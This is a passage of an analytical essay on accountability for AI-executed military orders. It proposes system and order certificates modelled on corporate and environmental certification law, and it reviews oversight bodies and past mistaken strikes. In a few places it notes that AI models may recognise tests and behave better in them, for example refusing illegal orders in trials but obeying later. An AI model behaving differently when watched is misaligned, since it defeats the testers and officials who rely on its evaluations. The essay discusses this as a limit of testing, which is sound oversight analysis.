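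Weapons do get a more independent examination. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it doubted the military services would judge their own weapons strictly enough. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, not to the people who run the weapons programmes. The services' test units usually carry out the trials, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The office approves the test plans, analyses the results and reports on whether the weapon works. A major programme can't go into full production until Congress has the report. The Secretary can still buy a weapon that did badly, much as a company can publish its accounts after its auditor has found its controls ineffective.

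In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected to save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. The office keeps its legal powers, and some of the work it has lost may have duplicated the services' own testing. But 46 people can't supervise as many trials or check as much data as 94 people with contractors. The Senate draft would nevertheless task the office with ensuring that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies. AI will probably take more effort to test than older equipment, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested.

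A new command could complicate the testing office's role. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Senate draft proposes a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services already test their own equipment, so this need not do harm if the testing office can still approve the plans and report the results. If it can't, the command that promotes autonomous systems would also be the main judge of whether they work. The Pentagon is moving quickly, and two months after the announcement Vincent (2026) reported new deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term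 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

GAO is more independent than the testing office because it belongs to Congress. Besides the gaps in monitoring, GAO reported that six of the 10 officials it surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. These findings are valuable, but they come from what officials told GAO about their projects, and GAO can only recommend changes.

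Inspectors general can investigate individual operations, including secret ones. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. However, the law lets the Secretary block an investigation that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers the block necessary for national security, though he must give Congress his reasons. The President can also replace the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

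Congressional committees have stronger powers, since they can demand documents, question officials behind closed doors and withhold money. The Pentagon must send them a report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Members can also press for answers before a policy changes, as Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) did in June 2026 when he asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new version of Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. But members who learn in a classified briefing that a system has been choosing the wrong targets can't tell the public or show the data to an engineer of their choice. How hard they press also depends on which party is in charge, whereas an auditor has to examine a company's accounts every year.

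### Who can complain, correct or refuse

A company's report reaches people who may profit from finding a mistake in it, such as investors betting that the share price will fall. Shareholders who lose money can sue. An order to attack usually has to stay secret until the attack begins, and much of the record may stay secret afterwards. Survivors often know best what went wrong, but they have little chance in an American court. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Its owners sued, denying any connection with terrorism, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that judges could not review the decision to attack.

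Journalists can sometimes supply the missing scrutiny. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first said it had prevented an attack. It admitted its mistake 19 days later, a week after The New York Times published evidence that the driver of the car worked for an aid group.

The military could correct its account of the Kabul strike, but it could not undo the deaths. A company that finds a false figure can restate its accounts and recover an executive's bonus, though investors who sold at the wrong price may still be worse off. Commanders can also withdraw a faulty AI system or limit where it operates, which protects the people it might have hit next. They may also be able to correct an AI-executed order while it is under way. If the systems attack the 200 coastal targets over three days and an officer discovers on the first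 morning that the target list is out of date, she can save lives by stopping the remaining attacks. The Senate draft would require a way for operators to intervene like this, but that would not reverse the harm from strikes already carried out.

A finance chief who is not ready to sign can get 15 more days for an annual report or five more for a quarterly one by notifying the SEC. She can also refuse and resign. A military officer, by contrast, must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. If he merely thinks an order needs more checking, he can object, but his superior decides. The Secretary of Defense has more freedom to wait, but waiting may give the enemy time to attack.

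Recent policy on counter-drone equipment adds pressure on officials who might refuse a request. In September 2026 Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, requires an executive to sign when she approves. The urgency makes sense for equipment that protects troops from drones, but if only refusals of AI-executed orders needed a signed justification, a doubtful official would find it easier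 to approve an order than to refuse it.

| What the corporate model depends on | Closest military counterpart | How well it corresponds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of correctness | Law of war and rules of engagement | Partial |
| Process repeated every quarter | Daily strike planning and routine defence | Strong for routine work, absent for a new war |
| Days or weeks to review | Deliberate planning and tests of the system in advance | Partial, and absent in an emergency |
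| Independent auditor | Testing office, GAO, inspectors general and committees | Partial for systems, absent for an order before its release |
| Publication to people who can complain or sue | Briefings to Congress and press investigations | Mostly absent |
| Correction after the event | Stopping an attack or repairing the system | Partial, but absent for people already killed |
| Freedom to delay or refuse | Objecting, and refusing clearly unlawful orders | Partial |

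### Accounts have enemies too

A supporter of the corporate model could fairly object that this comparison makes finance look too safe. Fraudsters also try to defeat controls, and they are better placed to do so than most enemies. The pump company's salesman knows which documents his colleagues will check, while an enemy usually has to fool the sensors from outside, for example with decoy missile launchers. So certification doesn't depend on everyone being honest, as long as somebody tests the controls against deception. Auditors still have an advantage over commanders because they can ask the distributor whether a suspicious sale took place, and a commander can't get that kind of confirmation from the enemy.

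Compensation can repair at least some of the damage from a false financial report, but it can't bring back someone killed by mistake. Financial harm can still be permanent, even when a company restates its accounts. Enron's employees lost retirement savings that many of them were too old to rebuild, and the roughly $7.2 billion that investors eventually recovered in settlements covered only part of their losses.

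The strongest part of the objection concerns trust. Commanders have always relied on staff whose work they could not check. Nobody thinks a general reckless for ordering a landing based on other officers' fuel counts and tide measurements. An approving official therefore doesn't need to understand every step of an AI system's plan to act responsibly.

But a human staff also gives the commander many chances to hear an objection. Suppose 20 officers work on a plan that mistakenly targets a school, and each has a 10 percent chance of noticing and saying so. If they act independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. An AI system that replaced all 20 would have to catch 88 percent of such mistakes to do as well. Real officers share the same maps and may hesitate to contradict each other, so the true figure is probably lower, and a good AI system might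 beat it. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could reduce errors, for instance by comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for human review. Such a check could catch a mistake that all 20 officers missed because they used the same old map.

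## What could an official truthfully certify about an AI-executed order?

An official who approves an AI-executed order can't truthfully certify that it will go as planned, because nobody knows beforehand what the systems will do at each step. She can certify what she ordered, what she read, whom she questioned and what they answered. Engineers and testers can certify how the systems have behaved so far. A test result may stay valid for months, while a warning about tonight's target may have arrived only an hour ago, so it makes sense to put these statements in two documents. A system certificate is a signed statement, renewed at intervals, about an AI system and the controls around it. An order certificate is a statement about one order that the official signs when she approves it.

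No government seems to use such a pair of certificates, and no published proposal appears to describe one. The model is built from the precedents. Sarbanes-Oxley provides the division between the signer's own conduct and other people's information, the Navy's submarine programme provides the independent reviewers, and the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, provides much of the wording.

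### The closest published proposals

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe how to turn a mission plan into rules that a machine can enforce, using a fictional search-and-rescue drone as their example. A planner writes the plan in the usual format for military orders and pairs its paragraphs with exact rules, such as a ban on leaving a certain valley or flying after noon. When an officer approves the plan, the approval also signs it cryptographically, and the drone's records name the officer as the person who set its limits. A chip in the drone checks each manoeuvre against the rules and blocks any that would break them, even if the drone has lost contact with its base. Some kinds of attack would require several officers to give their authority through separately run systems. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper and list testing in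 practice among their open questions.

This would partly solve the problem of blind signing, since the official would know that the drone can't leave the area she signed for. But a chip can check a position or a time much more reliably than it can check whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. If the rules permit attacks only on launchers and the recognition software mistakes a milk tanker for one, the chip will allow the attack. The official also only grants permission when she signs, and does not state that she asked how often the software makes that mistake.

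In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a proposal with a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a strike recommended by an ally's AI. The operator would read out the recommendation, the AI's confidence in it, the name of the model and the source of the data. In the most urgent cases the commander would sign a checklist of these four items. All four describe the AI system or its output, so the signature would add little independent evidence. The legal officer's question in the same proposal is more useful: is the target lawful on the verification the unit holds, "independent of the AI"?

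### The system certificate

The senior official responsible for putting the system into service would sign the system certificate, perhaps every six months. It would identify the exact version of the software and make four statements:

1. The system has certain controls, such as limits on where it can attack, a working stop command, and a record of how it chose each target.
2. Testers tried the system and its controls in the listed conditions, with the listed numbers of trials and failures.
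3. An assessor from outside the programme examined the evidence and has attached a separate opinion.
4. To the best of the signer's knowledge, the attached list contains every known weakness.

Only the last statement is limited to what the signer knows. She can check the other three against documents, and she has the authority to hold the system back until those documents exist. The Pentagon's testing office would be a natural assessor if it had enough staff.

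Each weakness on the list should restrict what officials may order. If tests showed that the system sometimes mistakes weather radars for air-defence radars in heavy rain, the certificate would bar its use in heavy rain until someone fixed the fault. Commanders would press for the repair because they couldn't use the system in those conditions, whereas the Pentagon's admissions about its financial controls had few consequences for it. Commanders would also have a reason to want the weakness left off the list, so the assessor needs to see the raw test results.

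The certificate should cover any AI that selects or ranks targets, even if a different system fires the missiles. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets even where a human formally remains in control. It recommends that, before buying these tools, the military set standards for their reliability and for how easily people can monitor them.

The system should also be tested on whether it refuses clearly illegal orders. Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use the term "law-following AI" for agents that refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An article in Lawfare contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the people they serve and have no such restraint. Human soldiers sometimes provide that restraint, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to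 ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. A certificate alone offers no protection against an official planning a coup, because she would sign a false one. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers build in rules requiring AI systems to follow the law. Forethought's policy ideas also include requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. The system certificate could report whether these safeguards worked in tests, though a model that recognises a test might refuse an illegal order there and obey it later.

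A significant change would void the certificate before its six months were up. Blycha and colleagues would tie the legal review of a weapon to a registered state of its model, so that an unauthorised update could cancel the system's authority automatically. Software can detect a changed model by comparing a code computed from its files with the one on record. That comparison can't detect that the enemy has started using better decoys, so the assessor would also need the power to void the certificate when conditions differ too much from those in the tests. Voiding it during a war could leave troops without a system they depend on. They could go back to the last certified version if somebody has kept it and it still works against the current threat.

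Some uses of AI should not be eligible for a certificate. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, "regardless of human oversight", and from directing human soldiers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) goes further and argues that a model's output should never directly trigger the use of force. Under this last rule, there would be no AI-executed attacks to certify. A government that rejected it would still need a list of forbidden uses, because officials could otherwise come to believe that enough paperwork justifies any use.

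### The order certificate

The best model for the order certificate is the certification that American plant managers and company officers already sign on discharge reports under the Clean Water Act. A business that discharges waste into a river needs a permit and has to report what it discharges. The signer usually didn't take the water samples. According to eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, she certifies that the report was prepared under her direction or supervision, using "a system designed to assure that qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information". She doesn't limit this statement to the best of her knowledge. She then certifies, "Based on my inquiry of the person or persons who manage the system" or of those who gathered the information, that the information is "to the best of my knowledge and belief, true, accurate, and complete".

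The Sarbanes-Oxley qualifier does not mention an inquiry, so the Ninth Circuit had to work out in *Jensen* what basis an officer needs. Signers of the water form certify that they made an inquiry, so someone who signs it without asking anybody has made a false statement even if every measurement is right. But the regulation does not specify how thorough the inquiry must be, so a signer could ask "Is this all correct?" and accept a nod. An order certificate should name the people the official questioned and include their answers.

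The water rules also limit who can sign. A plant manager may sign a permit application only if he can make major management decisions and can ensure that the plant has systems for collecting accurate information. He may sign routine reports for a more senior officer only if that officer has authorised him in writing and sent the authorisation to the regulator. A similar rule would stop a defence secretary from leaving the order certificate to a duty officer who has no power to delay the operation.

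Suppose an official has to approve an attack on an enemy's coastal air defences. Her certificate might read as follows.

| Statement | Knowledge qualifier? |
|---|---|
| 1. The aim of this order is to disable the air-defence radars on the attached list. It permits at most 40 engagements, inside the marked area, between 02:00 and 06:00 on 3 March. It permits no attack on anything else. | No |
| 2. I have read the whole order and the current system certificate, including the list of weaknesses. | No |
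| 3. I have questioned the six people named below and attach their signed answers. | No |
| 4. Based on my inquiry of those people, and to the best of my knowledge and belief, their answers are accurate and complete, and testers have tried the system in conditions like those of this operation. | Yes |
| 5. I attach the legal advice I received. I have followed it, except where I explain below. | No |
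| 6. To the best of my knowledge and belief, the attached list includes every unresolved warning about this operation. | Yes |
| 7. I have read each warning and have written beside it why I am going ahead. | No |
| 8. I have read the testers' estimate of the risk of an unauthorised engagement and approve the order in spite of that risk. | No |

The first statement sets limits, and software could enforce those on area, time and number of engagements in the way Blycha and colleagues suggest. Most of the other statements concern what the official did. She can't know whether the intelligence is right or whether a warning failed to reach her, so statements 4 and 6 include the qualifier. Unlike a chief financial officer, she can add reservations. If she doubts the information about one radar, she can write that down or take the radar off the list.

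Completing this certificate properly would take hours. A ship's crew with less than a minute to stop a missile could not do it, and neither could The Cove's commander in ninety seconds. In such cases the official would have to certify a standing order in advance. The order might allow the ship's systems to shoot down incoming missiles in a particular area for the next 24 hours, and the crew would act within those limits without a new certificate for each missile.

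### Who can vouch for what

The six people in statement 3 are sub-certifiers. Each signs only for what he or she can know at first hand.

| Sub-certifier | Can state at first hand | Cannot know at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which version it delivered, what it changed, and which failures it has seen | How the system will behave against this enemy |
| Tester | Which trials took place, in what conditions, and with what results | How the system behaves in conditions nobody tried |
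| Intelligence officer | Where the information about each target came from, how old it is, and what contradicts it | Who or what will be at the target when the attack begins |
| Legal adviser | Which facts he received and what he advised | Whether those facts are true |
| Cyber security officer | Whether the software in use matches the certified version, and which intrusions her team has found | Whether an intruder has escaped notice |
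| Field commander | Local conditions, the position of his own troops, and whether the stop command worked when he last tried it | Why the system prefers one target to another |

The six officials should answer questions that are as specific as possible. The intelligence officer, for example, should state when someone last confirmed that each building was still in military use, because a general statement that the intelligence is reliable would be easy to sign and hard to disprove. All six should also say whether they know of any reason to delay or change the operation. Each could send a copy of their answers to the inspector general before the attack, so that nobody can remove an awkward answer afterwards.

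If six signatures all depend on the same map, they may amount to one piece of evidence. The official should therefore ask which answers rest on a separate source, such as a drone the field commander had over the site that morning.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would base accountability on the controls and norms of a whole team of people and machines, rather than on one person's ability to understand or override a machine. The sub-certificates fit this idea, since no individual could know everything in the table. But making a whole unit accountable may leave no particular person accountable. Australian defence policy, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI. The order certificate would do something similar for each operation, with the sub-certifiers answering for their facts and the official answering for her decision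 to rely on them.

### What 600 clean trials would support

Suppose testers have run the system through 600 realistic trials with one engagement in each, and it has never attacked anything its orders did not permit. By the formula for samples without failures, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 percent per engagement. The coastal operation involves 40 engagements. If errors in them are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorised engagement at that bound is

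1 − (1 − p)^40 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. For an attack on 200 targets the figure would be about 63 percent.

An official who read only "600 trials, no failures" could easily conclude that the risk was negligible. An honest statement from the tester would be more like this: "The system made no unauthorised attack in 600 trials. It may never make one, but from these results we can't rule out a chance of up to about 18 percent that it will make at least one during your operation. We did not test it in heavy rain or against the enemy's newest decoys." The untested conditions matter because the 18 percent figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The figure also assumes that the system did not behave better because it recognised a test.

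To bring the limit for a 40-engagement operation down to 1 percent, the testers would need about 11,900 trials without a failure. Few militaries could stage that many with real equipment. Simulations could provide enough trials, but somebody would have to show that the simulations resembled the actual battlefield.

The official also needs to know whether errors are likely to occur one at a time or together. Suppose the only danger is an outdated map, which affects one operation in 200 and ruins all 40 engagements in that operation. The chance of any error in an operation is then 0.5 percent, compared with 18 percent if errors are independent. Both cases average 0.2 errors per operation, but an outdated map would produce 40 errors in one night. Running 600 trials with the same map also tests that map only once.

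Whether 18 percent is too high depends partly on the alternative. If human crews made an unauthorised attack in 1 percent of engagements, then over 40 engagements they would have a 33 percent chance of making at least one, and the AI system would be the safer choice even at its upper limit. The official could also release ten engagements at a time. The upper limit for the first ten is about 5 percent, and her staff could look for mistakes before she released the next ten.

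The certifying official should not have to decide during a crisis what failure rate is acceptable. In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets that rate beforehand. For weapons, that authority could be the defence secretary or Congress. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

### If signing becomes a habit

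An official who approves an operation every week may eventually sign as automatically as the mortgage companies' employees did. Something similar may already have happened in Gaza. The Cove recounts a 2024 report by +972 Magazine, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that described heavy reliance on target lists produced with AI and said personnel reportedly approved recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and said that its systems help human analysts and do not replace them. The Cove argues that an army needs a defined procedure whichever side is right, but that a commander can follow one faithfully and still accept the machine's recommendation without thinking it through.

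Standing orders for repetitive work would reduce the number of signatures. The Cove also suggests a second authority for strikes above a certain level of expected civilian harm, which would help if that person saw the evidence separately. Neither measure would show whether an official had questioned the six people she named.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) offers a better answer. It proposes that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could then privately question the technical staff who carried out the review. Malik and colleagues reason that a written summary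 is easy to invent, but that a false account is hard to keep consistent when someone asks which factors the reviewers weighed and who approved the result.

They concede that they know of no direct test of this idea, and that legislators tend to neglect such laborious oversight. Of the oversight bodies they examined in six democracies, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. An inspector general could use the same method on a sample of order certificates. If an official signed 100 certificates in a year and 20 were empty formalities, an inspector who chose ten at random and questioned the people behind them would have about a 90 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 20. If nobody asks such questions, the certificate will probably become a formality.

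### If the process was sound and people still died

The family of someone killed by mistake has little reason to care that the official read every warning before approving the order. Levy and Perl similarly complain that AI regulation substitutes oversight logs and appointed officers for evidence about results. The certificate could even do harm if officials treated a complete file as proof that they had done nothing wrong.

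An official can truthfully certify what she knew when she approved an order, but not how it will turn out. If the form required her to promise that no civilian would die, she would have to refuse almost every order or swear to something she could not know. The certificate can record what she knew. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that an audit trail "does not absolve a commander of responsibility" but provides the evidence needed to hold one to account. If a warning about a school was on her list, she can't claim that nobody told her. If the warning was missing but one of the six knew about the school, investigators know whom to question.

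The system certificate can also take account of outcomes. After each operation, the field commander would report any engagement that the order did not permit, and a single one would void the certificate until the testers had explained it. After 40 operations of 40 engagements each, the testers could add 1,600 real engagements to their 600 trials. If none had gone wrong and conditions had stayed much the same, the limit for the next operation would fall from 18 percent to about 5 percent. This works only if somebody independently finds out what each attack hit. The 2021 strike in Kabul, for example, would have been recorded as a success until journalists investigated it.

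## What could happen to an official who signed recklessly?

A US officer who lied on an order certificate could face up to five years in prison. One who signed recklessly might also have committed a crime, but the military prosecuted nobody after the two completed investigations of mistaken strikes that it has described in most detail. A defence secretary would be even harder to punish, because military criminal law does not generally apply to civilians.

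### Lies and neglect

The closest military counterpart to Section 906 is Article 107 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for the armed forces. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* applies it to a service member who signs an official document, including an order, "knowing it to be false" and "with intent to deceive". A defence lawyer's guide, *UCMJ Article 107*, gives the penalty as a dishonourable discharge and five years' confinement. An officer who certified that she had questioned six people when she had questioned none would probably be guilty. She would not be guilty if she had questioned them and too readily believed a doubtful answer.

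Civilians face a similar law, Section 1001 of the federal criminal code. It punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government, even if the statement is not under oath. The penalty is usually up to five years in prison.

An officer who signs carelessly could be charged with dereliction of duty under Article 92. The Department of Defense's list of elements requires that the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and failed in them wilfully or through "neglect or culpable inefficiency". Ordinary negligence is enough, so officers face a clearer rule than executives, for whom *Jensen* left the question open. According to the law-firm guide *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, the 2024 court-martial manual has separate, more serious grades for dereliction that results in death or grievous bodily harm. The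 maximum for simple neglect is three months' confinement, or 18 months if someone dies.

But a prosecutor first has to identify the duty that the official neglected. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons tells people who authorise their use to take "appropriate care", which is hard to turn into a criminal charge. An order certificate would help if a regulation required the official to question six named people and read every warning, because a court could recognise a failure to do so as a specific neglect.

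No military offence exactly covers recklessly signing a false certificate. If an officer's recklessness kills someone, prosecutors can consider a charge of involuntary manslaughter, which requires "culpable negligence", a disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others. They would also have to show that the killing was unlawful, which is difficult if the officer had some reason to think she was attacking a military target.

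The armed forces may remove a commander because of a "loss of confidence", without proving an offence. In August 2017, after two collisions killed 17 sailors, the Navy removed the vice admiral in charge of its Seventh Fleet, who had not been aboard either ship. Demotion and loss of pay usually require a finding about the officer's own conduct, and the military has no general equivalent of the corporate clawback for a commander whose subordinates broke the rules.

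### When the subordinate is a machine

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her troops' war crimes if she fails to prevent or punish them. This resembles an executive's responsibility for controls, but courts have disagreed about how much the commander must know to be guilty.

The harshest precedent is the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians in the Philippines. He said the American advance had cut him off from his forces. A US military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control them, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the Army hanged him. Many lawyers have since read the case as close to liability without fault, though the prosecution also argued that he must have permitted crimes so widespread.

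The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required more. A commander had to know of the crimes or have "reason to know" of them. In 2001 its appeals judges held that a commander had "reason to know" if she had information available that would put her on notice. An unread report in her office could be enough, but she was not guilty merely because she had failed to look for information. The test is similar to the "red flags" in *Garfield*.

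Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has two tests for holding superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes. A military commander is liable if she "should have known" of the crimes, which is close to negligence. A civilian superior must have known of them or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A defence secretary would therefore face a more lenient test than her generals, although she may have more power over the controls. The United States has not joined the court.

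All these tests require a crime by a subordinate. If an AI system mistakes a school for a barracks and attacks it, the system has no intent that a court could judge, so there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. She also cannot punish the software, though she can withdraw it from use. The doctrine still applies if a human subordinate deliberately uses the system to attack a school.

Some scholars would treat the commander as committing the crime, with the system as her instrument. Jens David Ohlin argued in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) that this is possible whatever the machine's moral status. This approach works well if she knows the system will attack civilians, but less well if she only takes an unjustified risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge.

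Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) would instead make the state pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons, even if no person was at fault. This would help the victims' families but might have no consequences for the approving official. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic concluded in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that the lack of accountability was a reason to ban fully autonomous weapons.

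A charge of false certification avoids part of the problem because it concerns the official's own conduct. An official who lied about reading the warnings could be guilty whether or not the machine's mistake counted as anyone's war crime, just as accurate figures did not protect the chief executive in *Gault*.

### Who is shielded

Investors' lawsuits are one of the main threats to a reckless executive, but victims of a military strike can rarely sue the official who approved it. When a federal employee injures someone in the course of his work, a 1988 law generally makes the government the defendant in his place. The law that allows people to sue the government excludes injuries abroad and those arising from wartime combat. The Supreme Court has also become very reluctant to let people sue officials for damages over national security decisions. A 1950 ruling bars American soldiers from suing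 the government over injuries connected with their service.

A president has a further protection. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone. He has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts and none for his private acts. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the case poses no danger of intruding on the functions of the executive branch, and they may not ask about his motives.

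The Court did not decide which category each kind of military order falls into, but it named commanding the armed forces among the president's duties. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival would be immune. The majority accused the dissenters of "fear mongering".

The decision does not protect the defence secretary, who could still face charges for a false statement. The War Crimes Act of 1996 also applies to American civilians, though several of its offences, including murder, exclude deaths incidental to a lawful attack. But the president appoints the leaders of the Justice Department and can pardon federal crimes, including those tried by court-martial. If the secretary approved an order the president wanted, a prosecution during that presidency would be unlikely.

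That leaves dismissal and impeachment. On 10 November 2026 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send eight articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to a committee, which stopped them for the rest of that Congress. The charges included ignoring laws meant to reduce civilian casualties, Shorman reports in *US House GOP blocks effort to impeach Hegseth*. Hegseth called the effort a "farce" and said his orders had been lawful. Eleven Democrats did not vote, and eight more votes against the motion would have defeated it, according to Daily Sabah's *House thwarts bid to impeach US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth*. The House could try again in January under Democratic control, but removing him would take two-thirds of the Senate. The outcome of an impeachment depends heavily on which party has the votes.

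| What the signer did | Company executive | Military officer | Civilian official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | Section 906, up to 20 years | Article 107, up to five years | Section 1001, usually up to five years |
| Ignored an obvious danger | Fraud lawsuit | Dereliction, or manslaughter if the killing was unlawful | Little besides dismissal or impeachment |
| Was careless | Rule 13a-14, perhaps | Dereliction | Little besides dismissal or impeachment |
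| Failed to control others | Repayment of bonus after misconduct | Command responsibility, if they committed crimes | Command responsibility, under a narrower test in the Rome Statute |
| Did nothing wrong | Repayment of bonus or excess pay | Removal from command | Dismissal |

### What happened after three mistaken strikes

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces there, said the following month that the crew had been looking for a different building, which the Taliban held. Their targeting system had pointed to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had the same coordinates on a list of protected sites, but nobody noticed the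 match.

*Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike*, a summary by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, says Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The investigation identified 16 people for possible discipline, but nobody faced criminal charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer was suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan, seven received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling, and two had to retrain.

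The military said "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. According to Courthouse News, John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong". Even if the military was right, its argument does not explain why it prosecuted nobody for dereliction, which requires no intent to attack civilians. A reprimand can end an officer's career, but it is a mild response to a violation that killed 42 people.

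The August 2021 strike in Kabul had even fewer consequences for those involved. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual. He blamed "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). One cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs (Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). The video showed a child two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports.

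Two senior commanders then reviewed Said's findings and did not recommend punishing anyone. In SBS's *No US troops to be punished over Kabul drone strike*, the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, blames a breakdown in process and denies that negligence, misconduct or poor leadership caused the strike. He may be right about each person involved, but investigators who look only for one person whose mistake was bad enough to punish will often find nobody when a dozen people have each made a small one. The public can't easily judge whether that happened here, because the Pentagon classified the report and released only a fact sheet.

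AI played a part in the most recent of the three strikes. On 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit the school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said the US database still listed the site as a military facility, although satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade. One analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

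The school was entered into Maven, AI-enabled software made by Palantir that helps officers choose and coordinate targets. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies. People still reviewed the targets, so this was not an AI-executed order, but those staff seem to have relied on a check that the software was not performing.

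Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told CNN that Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers (Cohen, 2026, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Pentagon officials later planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon had apparently still not released the report by early December, and it has announced no discipline. UN investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

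### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish fears that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human closest to the system can absorb the blame even if he had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming him protects the technology's reputation and the people who built it.

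One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but its light on the control panel went off because the valve had received the signal to close. The operators reasonably thought it had closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

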